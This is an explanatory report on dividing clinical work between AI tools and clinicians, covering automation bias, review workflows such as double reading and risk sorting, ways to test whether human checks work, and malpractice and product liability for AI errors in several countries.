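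The case for having a person review every result is weak when the reviewer sees only what the tool saw, errors are rare and hard to spot, and delay causes patients to miss treatment. For a low-risk step, such as clearing a plainly normal screening photograph, careful testing and regular checks on a sample of results may protect patients better than having a person sign off on each one.

A dangerous step should not be fully automated just because the human check on it is weak. If doctors can't reliably spot a wrong methotrexate dose in a draft, the practice should rely on the fixed rule that blocks such doses, redesign the check or keep the step manual.

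### A decision table

A team can use this table for one step at a time, and for one group of patients at a time if their risks differ. Most steps will have mixed answers. If nobody is accountable for a step, it should not be automated, whatever the answers in the other rows. For the remaining steps, the team should compare the harm from the tool's failures with the harm patients would suffer without the tool, and record the reasons for its choice.

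| Question | Points to manual | Points to shared | Points to fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst failure, and can anyone undo it? | Grave and permanent, with no way to limit it | Serious, but a person can prevent it | Minor or reversible, or waiting for a person would be worse |
| Can a person detect it in time? | Only by doing the whole task | Yes, with information the tool lacks | No, or a check adds little, and tests show the failure is rare |
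| What does checking cost? | As much as doing the task | Much less than doing the task | More than it saves, including harm from delay |
| How well defined is the task? | Goals are unclear or depend on the patient's values | Mostly clear, with exceptions a person can recognise | One narrow question with an answer that someone can verify |
| Is the case like those in the tests? | No, or such cases are too rare to test | Usually, and staff can spot the exceptions | Yes, and the system diverts the exceptions |
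| What happens without the tool? | Patients get good care promptly | Care is available but slow or uneven | Many patients get no care, or get it too late |
| Who can answer for the result? | Only the clinician who makes the decision | A clinician with real power to change the output | A named organisation that keeps records, reviews samples and can stop the tool |

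## Designing a shared process so that the human check works

The simplest way for software and a clinician to share a step is to show the clinician a draft with an "approve" button, and one experiment shows how weak that check can be. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors missed each error, and they sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics adds that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error in it. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

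In a designed process, somebody has settled in advance what the clinician checks, with what information and for how long. The repeat-prescription practice handles 1,200 requests a month, or about 60 per working day, and could settle these points as follows:

| Point to settle | Sign-off only | Designed process |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the case first | The draft is on screen when the doctor opens the request | For high-risk medicines, the doctor records a decision before the draft appears |
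| What triggers a hand-over | Nothing, as the model drafts every request | A missing or scanned blood test sends the request to a doctor without a draft |
| Time allowed | Whatever is left after the clinic | An hour a day in the rota, or one minute per draft |
| Evidence shown | The model's reason | The dose, the last blood result and its date, straight from the record |
| Power to overrule | Approving takes one click, rejecting takes a written explanation | Both take one click |
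| What happens when the two disagree | The doctor's decision stands and nobody looks at it again | If the model has flagged a severe allergy and the doctor wants to issue anyway, a pharmacist reviews the request that day |

Gitau also recommends making it easy to disagree with the software and having clinicians explicitly confirm each AI recommendation before it enters the record. Confirmation is useful for documenting who made the decision, but it won't make clinicians read the recommendation more carefully.

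Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, propose a standard for dividing work between doctors and software. A division is good enough if no other would give patients better results, counting their satisfaction and fairness between groups as well as average health. The standard applies to the final decisions that doctor and software reach together, so a more accurate model doesn't meet the standard if doctors use it badly.

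### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Steps | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI answers, then the clinician reviews the answer and decides | The clinician adopts a wrong answer, or searches less where the AI marked nothing |
| Clinician first | The clinician decides, the AI comments, and the clinician keeps or changes the decision | The clinician drops a right answer, or takes the AI's agreement as proof |
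| Independent double reading | Each decides without seeing the other's answer, and someone settles disagreements | Both miss the same case, or the person settling it dismisses a correct finding |
| Sorting by risk | The AI scores every case, and low-risk cases get less human attention | A dangerous case lands in the low-risk group and gets a quick look |
| Abstaining | The AI withholds doubtful answers and the clinician decides those alone | The clinician takes the missing answer to mean that nothing is wrong |

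### Who should go first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two arrangements. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. The team had instructed it to assess each case separately, then list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticise each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI went first. When the doctors went first, they scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers and 82% afterwards.

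The 3-point gap between the AI-first and clinician-first groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). But the AI alone averaged 87%, so any arrangement that pulled doctors towards its answers would have scored well. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. In the clinician-first group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

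In the trial's clinician-first group, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Telling the model to disregard the doctor's answers did not reliably prevent this overlap. A second opinion that copies the first is of little use, so hospitals should give the software the doctor's answer only after it has given its own.

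In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot barely improved doctors' scores on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the difference. That is plausible, but their trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and only 8% of its doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues call their results exploratory.

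Showing readers the AI's result first is particularly risky when the AI finds nothing. In the eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, sensitivity fell sharply on cancers the software had failed to mark. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the readers also searched those images slightly less, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. False marks did less damage. On scans where the software had marked a harmless area, specificity was higher with AI (39%) than without it (21%). Practice may explain some of that improvement, though not the fall in sensitivity, because the readers always used the AI in the second round, six weeks after the first (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*).

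German breast screening has tried an AI check after the radiologist's own reading. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied about 462,000 women. Two radiologists read each woman's scans. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged a scan clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Alerts appeared for 2,233 of 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer, though the other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

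Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and did so without calling back more women for further tests. They chose which scans to read with the AI. The researchers adjusted for this, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence. At least one author is affiliated with the software's maker.

The German alert goes back to the person who has just cleared the scan and may not want to change that decision. In a workflow that Hall (2026) describes, such scans go to a breast specialist instead.

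Agreement between doctor and AI can also cause trouble, because it can make the doctor more confident without prompting a second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their answers. When they kept their rating but became more confident, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

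### Independent readers and sorting by risk

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score sent a scan to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Hiding the results keeps the AI from influencing the first readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, with a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The people in the discussion still have to take seriously a finding that only the software made.

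In the MASAI trial, also in Sweden, only scans the software rated high-risk went to two radiologists. About 90% of scans got a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and Lund University reports that this cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without.

A single reader with AI support did not appear to miss more cancers. Interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI support, though that could be due to chance, and fewer of them were large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity with AI support (80.5% against 73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

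Finding cancers that would never have made anyone ill also raises sensitivity, so the interval cancers are better evidence of safety. MASAI supports using sorting, marking and at least one radiologist per scan together, but can't show how much each part contributed.

Sorting by risk could fail in the low-risk group, where readers expect to find nothing. People miss a target more often when it is rarer, as the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The German software tagged more than half of all scans "normal", and the two radiologists together found only about one cancer per 5,800 tagged scans. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan, compared with 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

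In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 tagged scans, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where the software had made the same judgement but nobody saw the tag, they found it in 25 of 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The cancer counts are small and women were not randomly assigned to the groups, so this is only a hint that the tag made readers overlook cancers. To find out, the programme would have to count interval cancers among the women with tagged scans.

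The human check on low-risk cases takes about 84 hours of reading for each of those 20 cancers. This assumes that every tagged scan in the AI group is read once, at an average of 39 seconds each, for a total of about 1,680 hours. The check also led to 1,905 recalls. A screening programme might still want the check, but could probably find more cancers by spending some of those hours on the riskier scans.

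### When the AI abstains

Selective prediction should prevent automation bias by hiding the answers most likely to mislead. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in the study of 259 clinicians treating respiratory failure by replacing wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong predictions, and 55% when they saw the message instead. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

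The two kinds of error responded differently:

| | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Missed treatment may well be the worse error here, since a patient with untreated pneumonia can deteriorate quickly.

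Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and the AI often withheld its answer on one while giving it on the others. A doctor who reads "heart failure: likely" has an explanation for the breathlessness and may stop looking, so "pneumonia: the model defers to you" comes across as "probably not pneumonia". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have understood the deferral as a negative result, or that the conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily. The study did not test either explanation.

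Every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a one-off explanation was not enough. Missed treatment rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 points among the rest. Experience may explain the difference, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

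A real tool would probably do worse at choosing which predictions to hide. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A hospital's software has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence.

The repeat-prescription practice could avoid the half-empty screen by having the software withhold the whole draft when the model can't assess one part of a request. The request would then go to the ordinary manual queue, where it would look like any other. In a hospital, the form could require a separate yes or no for each condition the AI skipped. Both ideas follow from the results, but no trial has tested either.

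### Which other remedies work

Fixed safety rules don't depend on anyone's attention. The practice's block on daily methotrexate works as well on the last draft of a busy day as on the first, and takes no time unless it is triggered. It can still fail if the dose is typed as free text that the rule doesn't check, and a rule for allergies is useless when nobody has recorded the allergy. Blocking is suitable only for errors that have no legitimate exceptions.

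Most drug interactions have exceptions, so software usually gives a warning that the doctor can dismiss. These warnings can lead to alert fatigue. Suppose warnings appear on 30% of the practice's requests and 1 in 50 matters. The doctor then sees 18 a day, with an important one about every three days, and will probably learn to click past them. Gemma Altinger, a behavioural economist quoted by RheumNow, warns that the growing number of alerts could do more harm than good if they rest on outdated evidence. The German cancer alert appeared on fewer than 1% of scans, and about 1 in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. A practice could aim for similar rates by keeping only the warnings that often change what doctors do.

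Confidence displays have the most direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and accuracy rating produced by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

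Other models can probably detect errors that researchers insert more easily than errors that arise naturally, because a case that causes one model to make a natural error may cause the others to make it too. The light would then be green for a wrong answer. If the light were often amber, clinicians would also come to ignore it, as they do other alerts.

Explanations have been less effective. They barely helped clinicians using a deliberately biased model, and in the skin study, cited passages made wrong answers more convincing. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, extra information about a tool did not significantly change doctors' confidence in their decisions. An explanation, such as "last kidney test: 14 months ago", is more likely to help if the doctor can quickly check it against the patient's record.

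Clinicians take longer when they must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, and 92 seconds longer once the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. That delay is bearable on cases that take over ten minutes, but it could double the time spent on a one-minute repeat prescription, so the practice should reserve this method for medicines where a mistake could kill. Answering first should at least preserve a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's draft, which makes later errors easier to trace.

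Training alone looks insufficient, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of it and planted errors still lowered their scores. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends practising on deliberately wrong AI advice, and pausing to reconsider when the AI's output conflicts with bedside findings. Both are sensible, but they take staff time, and the article presents them as advice, not as tested remedies.

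Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert during ordinary work, because one could appear at any time. None of these studies tested that effect, so for now the better reason to plant errors is to measure how well the human check works.

### How to tell whether a check is real

Suppose the practice plants one wrong draft per working day for a month, 20 in all, and a pharmacist stops each one before it reaches a patient. If the doctors catch 14, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. This rules out a near-perfect check but doesn't distinguish a mediocre one from a good one. The catch rate also depends on which errors the practice plants. A doctor who spots a tenfold overdose may still miss an overdue blood test, so the planted errors should resemble those from the silent trial.

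Planted errors should also be rare. If a fifth of the drafts in a test are wrong, reviewers may search harder than they would on a normal day. The practice also has to count the correct drafts that doctors reject.

Time per case is easier to collect because the software can log it. The practice could time a few doctors doing a full comparison with the record. If that takes at least 40 seconds and the usual approval takes eight, most drafts are not getting a full comparison. A long time is much weaker evidence that a draft did get one, because the doctor may have been on the phone with the draft open. Averages can also mislead. The German readers averaged 39 seconds on "normal" scans, more than twice the median, because some scans took far longer than most.

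The override rate is the share of drafts that the clinician changes or rejects. It means little without an estimate of how many drafts should be changed or rejected. In the practice's silent trial, the pharmacist preferred the doctor's decision to the model's draft in 60 of 1,200 cases, or 5%. After launch, if doctors overrule only 12 of 1,200 drafts in a month, and the model and requests haven't changed, they are accepting at least 48 drafts that are worse than the decisions they would have made themselves. Even a 5% override rate wouldn't show that the check works, since the doctors might be overruling the wrong 60 drafts. The expected rate also falls when the model improves, so the practice needs a new estimate after each update.

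The practice should also check what happened after its last ten or so overrides. If staff issued the model's draft anyway, or a manager told the doctor to stop slowing the queue, the doctor doesn't really have the power to overrule the tool.

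## Who is liable in law when the tool is wrong

Suppose the repeat-prescription practice harms a patient. The latest kidney test arrived as a scanned letter that the software couldn't read, so the model drafted "issue" at the usual dose and the doctor approved it. The dose was too high and damaged the patient's kidneys further. The patient could seek compensation from the doctor, the practice or the developer, and would have to prove something different against each.

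| Claim | What the patient has to prove | Why AI makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Against the clinician, for negligence | A competent colleague would have acted differently, and this would have prevented the injury | There may be no established way to check the tool's output |
| Against the hospital, for its staff | A member of staff was negligent at work | The software may be wrong without any member of staff being careless |
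| Against the hospital, for its own negligence | It chose, maintained or checked the tool with too little care | Few hospitals have long-standing habits to compare it with |
| Against the developer, for a defective product | The software had a defect that caused the injury | The patient can't see how the model works, and a court may not count software as a product |

### The three routes to compensation

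Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The patient has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague and caused an injury by doing so, and has to prove that each of these is more likely than not. A doctor plainly owes a duty to a patient, so most disputes are about whether the doctor met the standard and whether the failure caused the injury.

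In this example, the patient would argue that a competent doctor looks for a recent kidney test before approving the drug. The doctor might answer that nothing on the screen suggested a missing result, and that other practices approve such drafts the same way. Courts rely on expert witnesses to say what competent doctors do, but an expert may struggle to describe normal practice for software that clinics have used for only a few months.

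Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, point out that models work better for some groups of patients than for others. This makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. A failure-mode analysis could make this easier to prove. If the practice had listed scanned letters as a danger and told its doctors, this doctor could hardly call the failure unforeseeable. English courts take into account any relevant knowledge a person has beyond the ordinary, according to Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. The added risk of liability is a poor reason to avoid the analysis, because failing to look for dangers may itself be negligent.

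The patient must also prove that the dose did the damage. Someone whose kidneys were already failing might have got worse anyway.

A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of its employees at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which complicates a claim against the hospital. The patient may still win if the hospital presented the doctor as its own. Berz notes that the software is a product that a distant company designs and controls, not an employee. The rule on employee negligence therefore doesn't easily extend to faulty software.

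The hospital can also be negligent in its own right. For example, the practice might have known that some results came as scanned letters and launched the software anyway. US hospitals already have to check doctors' competence before letting them treat patients, and a patient could argue that hospitals owe similar care when choosing software. But courts judge a hospital partly by what other hospitals do, and hospitals have few established customs for choosing software yet. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, an older case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court left open how far a hospital must investigate the products it uses. It said that a duty to investigate would be unwise if it cost a great deal and added little to safety.

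Product liability is the main legal basis for suing the developer. It is usually strict, so the patient has to show a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings but does not have to prove carelessness. A warning might be inadequate if, for example, the developer didn't disclose that the training data included very few Black patients.

US courts have hesitated to apply product liability rules to medical software, partly because it isn't a tangible object and partly because a doctor makes the final decision. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. Mello and Guha found that a wrong output alone was not enough, because patients had to show how and why the error occurred. Even the developers of a trained model may not know this. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that patients may therefore sue the clinician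 because it is simpler, even when the fault lies in the software.

Federal approval can block a claim too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court stopped patients from bringing state-law claims about the safety of a device that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. The Court had allowed such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where the FDA had cleared the device only as equivalent to one already on sale. Almost all the AI devices on the US market by 2024 had come through this easier route, so few of their makers could rely on *Riegel* to block a claim.

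### Following or rejecting the advice

Legal scholars classify a doctor's potential liability by whether the AI's advice matched standard care, whether it was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it. Suppose a cancer tool recommends either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one and, for simplicity, that one dose helps the patient and the other injures them.

| AI recommends | Was it right? | The doctor | What happens | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
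|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Follows | Patient does well | No, there is no injury |
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejects | Injury from the unusual dose | Yes |
| Standard dose | No | Follows | Injury from the standard dose | No |
| Standard dose | No | Rejects | Patient does well | No, there is no injury |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Follows | Patient does well | No, there is no injury |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Rejects | Injury from the standard dose | No, though this could change |
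| Unusual dose | No | Follows | Injury from the unusual dose | Yes, though this could change |
| Unusual dose | No | Rejects | Patient does well | No, there is no injury |

Patients are harmed in four of the eight rows. Whatever the AI advised, the doctor is exposed to liability in the two where the patient got the unusual dose and protected in the two where the patient got the standard dose.

The grid therefore favors customary care even when the AI's recommendation is more likely to be right. Suppose the tool recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right for 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it injures 10 patients and could be liable to all 10, while a doctor who always rejects it injures 90 and is probably liable to none.

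Two rows could change as AI becomes normal in medicine. If competent doctors in a specialty generally follow a tool, following it becomes standard care, and a doctor who rejects its good advice may then risk liability. Doctors who follow a tool's bad advice will probably gain protection sooner, because US courts often accept a practice that a respectable minority of doctors follows. The same rule protects doctors who keep to the older method, so a sudden duty to follow the tool is unlikely.

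#### How people judge the four injuries

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge doctors as the grid predicts. They wrote four versions of a case in which a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy, one for each row with an injury. In 2023 and 2024, 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians each read one version. The US and German adults imagined themselves as jurors, while the physicians imagined themselves as medical experts, because German courts appoint independent experts whose opinion is often decisive. All participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

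| The doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed unusual advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The article prints the physicians' rating for following unusual advice as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

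All three groups judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who followed it, as the grid predicts. But they rated following and rejecting unusual advice about equally, whereas in the grid only the doctor who follows such advice is at risk. The physicians rated following unusual advice as highly as following standard advice. A tool's recommendation seems to make an unusual treatment look more reasonable than it would under the traditional rule.

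These ratings give doctors only limited reassurance. The differences are small, and every average is above the middle of the scale, including the one for rejecting standard advice. The participants read a short text, whereas a real jury hears from experts on both sides and argues about the verdict. The text also described the tool as one the hospital used routinely, so the results may not apply to a doctor who consults a chatbot on a personal phone.

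### Must a doctor defer to a better machine?

Berz argues that under English law, a doctor isn't negligent merely for declining to defer to a machine that performs better on average. The starting point is *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs. Medical opinion differed on whether to use the drugs, and the court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

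Negligence concerns whether a decision was reasonable when the doctor made it, not whether it turned out to be right. Berz reasons that a doctor can act only on what someone in that position could understand. If a tool gives an answer without a basis the doctor can examine, the doctor can't tell whether the patient belongs to a group for which the tool often fails. Berz concludes that doctors should have a duty to rely on a tool only when an institution has validated and endorsed it, they know enough about how it works and where it fails, and each output comes with enough information to interpret it.

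Berz quotes Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some fields. They warned that doctors who always had to defer to the machine might lose the skill to notice when it was wrong. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes a similar argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using an accurate tool that would have prevented an error.

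English case law gives this side some support. Under *Bolitho*, a court can find that a common medical practice has become illogical. In *Marriott v. West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), the court was prepared to question a doctor's failure to refer a patient for available tests, because even a small chance of serious harm made that failure hard to defend. If a cheap, well-tested tool reliably caught a deadly disease, showing that most doctors don't use it might not be a good enough defence.

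The two sides are partly judging different things. A doctor who often overrules a more accurate tool will usually make care worse overall. But a court considers one patient's case, where the doctor may have had a good reason to overrule the tool, such as a symptom missing from the record. Berz's argument is persuasive for a doctor with such a reason, but weaker for one who ignores a validated tool out of habit.

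Berz's test assumes that information about an output helps doctors judge it, but in the study of 457 clinicians, explanations did little to help them spot a biased model's mistakes. A hospital could meet the test without its doctors being any better able to tell good advice from bad.

Opacity can also leave gaps in the evidence. Berz finds that existing case law lets courts draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control. If the repeat-prescription practice had deleted the model's draft, a court might count the missing draft against the practice instead of the patient.

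### What courts have decided

Courts have decided few cases about AI, so lawyers look to older disputes about software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, including some from outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups.

Some patients have sued over software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medicine when they hadn't. A process map can reveal this kind of display failure. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients accused the hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could bring an ordinary negligence claim instead of a malpractice claim because the software performed an administrative function.

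Other cases involved software that advises on care. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence agreement with its customer gave physicians the final decision.

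The remaining group involved software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The defendants were the physicians, a technician and the clinic. In other device cases, patients who sued the developer often lost because they could point to the malfunction but not to a specific design flaw.

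Some courts allowed negligence claims against developers. But in a case outside medicine, a court dismissed design-defect claims because it did not consider algorithms to be products, and because liability might conflict with the right to free speech. The 51 decisions can't show how often patients win, since most malpractice disputes settle privately. Most also concern conventional software. Mello and Guha warn that courts don't seem to distinguish it from AI, so a ruling about a faulty screen could influence a later case about a trained model.

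*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts still saw few established precedents on AI and malpractice in November 2026. Some newer disputes concern disclosure or misuse rather than a tool's wrong answer. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* discusses a class action against Sharp HealthCare in California as one of several cases that raise questions about what doctors must tell patients. Another dispute concerns a Shanghai pharmacy chain that used AI to produce 350 fake prescriptions in four days, which can be condemned without a new theory of negligence.

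*Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition*, a study of AI for diagnosing children's diseases, concludes that liability was misplaced in 11 of the 17 disputes it examined. In some, hospitals were blamed for defects in the algorithm, while in others, developers had to pay too much for mistakes in how hospitals used it. The paper gives both 12 and 17 as the number of misdiagnosis cases, so its percentages are unreliable, but its examples still show that the error can favour either side.

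### How the rules differ between countries

#### United States

Health care providers are still liable in most US states when an AI tool harms a patient, Brian Anderson told Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, a group that works on standards for medical AI. He described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. Utah was considering shared liability. Anderson took Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a sign that technology companies may accept some of the risk.

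The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients, and argues that developers and hospitals also have responsibilities, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

Federal law also affects who carries the risk, because it defines which software the FDA regulates as a device. Some software that supports clinical decisions falls outside that definition if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, on the assumption that they then don't have to rely on it. A developer whose software explains its advice clearly may therefore avoid FDA review and have a stronger argument that the clinician made the decision.

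That arrangement removes an outside check on the tool and makes the clinician's check more important. But clinicians who are able to review a recommendation may not have time to, and seeing the basis for wrong advice can make it more convincing, as it seemed to in the skin-disease study.

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including medical devices. It is a safety law and doesn't decide who pays compensation. But Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) argue in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that it can still push liability towards doctors, because a person with a formal duty to supervise is an obvious person to blame. Article 14, which sets the oversight requirement, gives little detail on how to make that oversight effective.

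In one hypothetical case, a clinic buys an accurate, fast tool and tells its physicians to review the output instead of assessing patients fully. Because reviewing takes less time, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. The physicians then have to decide so quickly that most accept whatever the tool suggests. Although the clinic formally has human oversight, its physicians risk becoming what critics call a "liability sponge", taking the blame for a workflow they didn't design.

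The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. Berz notes that the proposal treated a doctor acting on AI advice as an ordinary negligence case. She disagrees, because the doctor may be unable to examine the AI's reasoning or recognise a misleading pattern in the data. Without the directive, negligence claims depend on each country's own law. A separate EU directive covers claims against the makers of defective products.

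#### England, Germany and Japan

English courts give great weight to guidelines from bodies such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Following one is usually strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from one needs to explain why. As in the grid, this encourages doctors to stick to customary care. If a doctor departs from a guideline because a tool recommended it, the tool's recommendation may be a weak explanation unless the doctor can say why it suited the patient.

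Doctors in England must also tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and its alternatives. Berz treats informed consent as a condition of using clinical AI lawfully. A doctor could therefore face a claim for failing to disclose a risk, separately from any claim about a wrong decision.

Negligence has much the same elements in Germany as in the United States, but German judges take a more active part and appoint their own experts. The high ratings that German physicians gave in the chemotherapy experiment may therefore matter more in a German court than the views of the public. Japan treats medical AI as a tool and leaves the final diagnosis to the physician, under a 2018 notification from its health ministry. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* questions whether this approach is still adequate now that AI has more influence on which patients doctors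 see first and what they decide.

### Whom people blame

Most patients never reach a court judgment. Whom ordinary people blame affects whether patients complain or sue, and whether a hospital settles.

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. People held the hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to consider legal action, when AI had been involved than when only a human doctor had. In the second experiment, the AI either did the main task under limited supervision, produced an answer that the physician reviewed, or gave input that the physician actively worked into an independent assessment. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that people blamed the hospital significantly less in the last, interactive version and were less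 likely to file a complaint.

The researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative process, and the university's Institute of Metabolic Science stresses that physicians' oversight should be visible and, more importantly, meaningful. The experiments measured reactions to a description, so a hospital might reduce complaints by calling a quick sign-off "collaboration" without catching any more errors.

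Jurors may be harder on a doctor who disagrees with the AI. Bettelheim describes simulated trials of radiologists who missed a diagnosis. When the radiologist had dismissed a correct AI warning, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time over a missed brain bleed and 78.7% over a missed lung cancer. They did so less often when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

This gives radiologists a reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even if they are confident it is a false alarm. The patient then bears the cost, worry and discomfort. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, is concerned that AI will encourage such defensive medicine.

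Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. The error rate matters because the trial is about a case in which the AI's warning was right. Most alerts in the German breast-screening programme did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist who dismissed one would usually have been correct. A juror who doesn't know this may think an alert almost proves disease.

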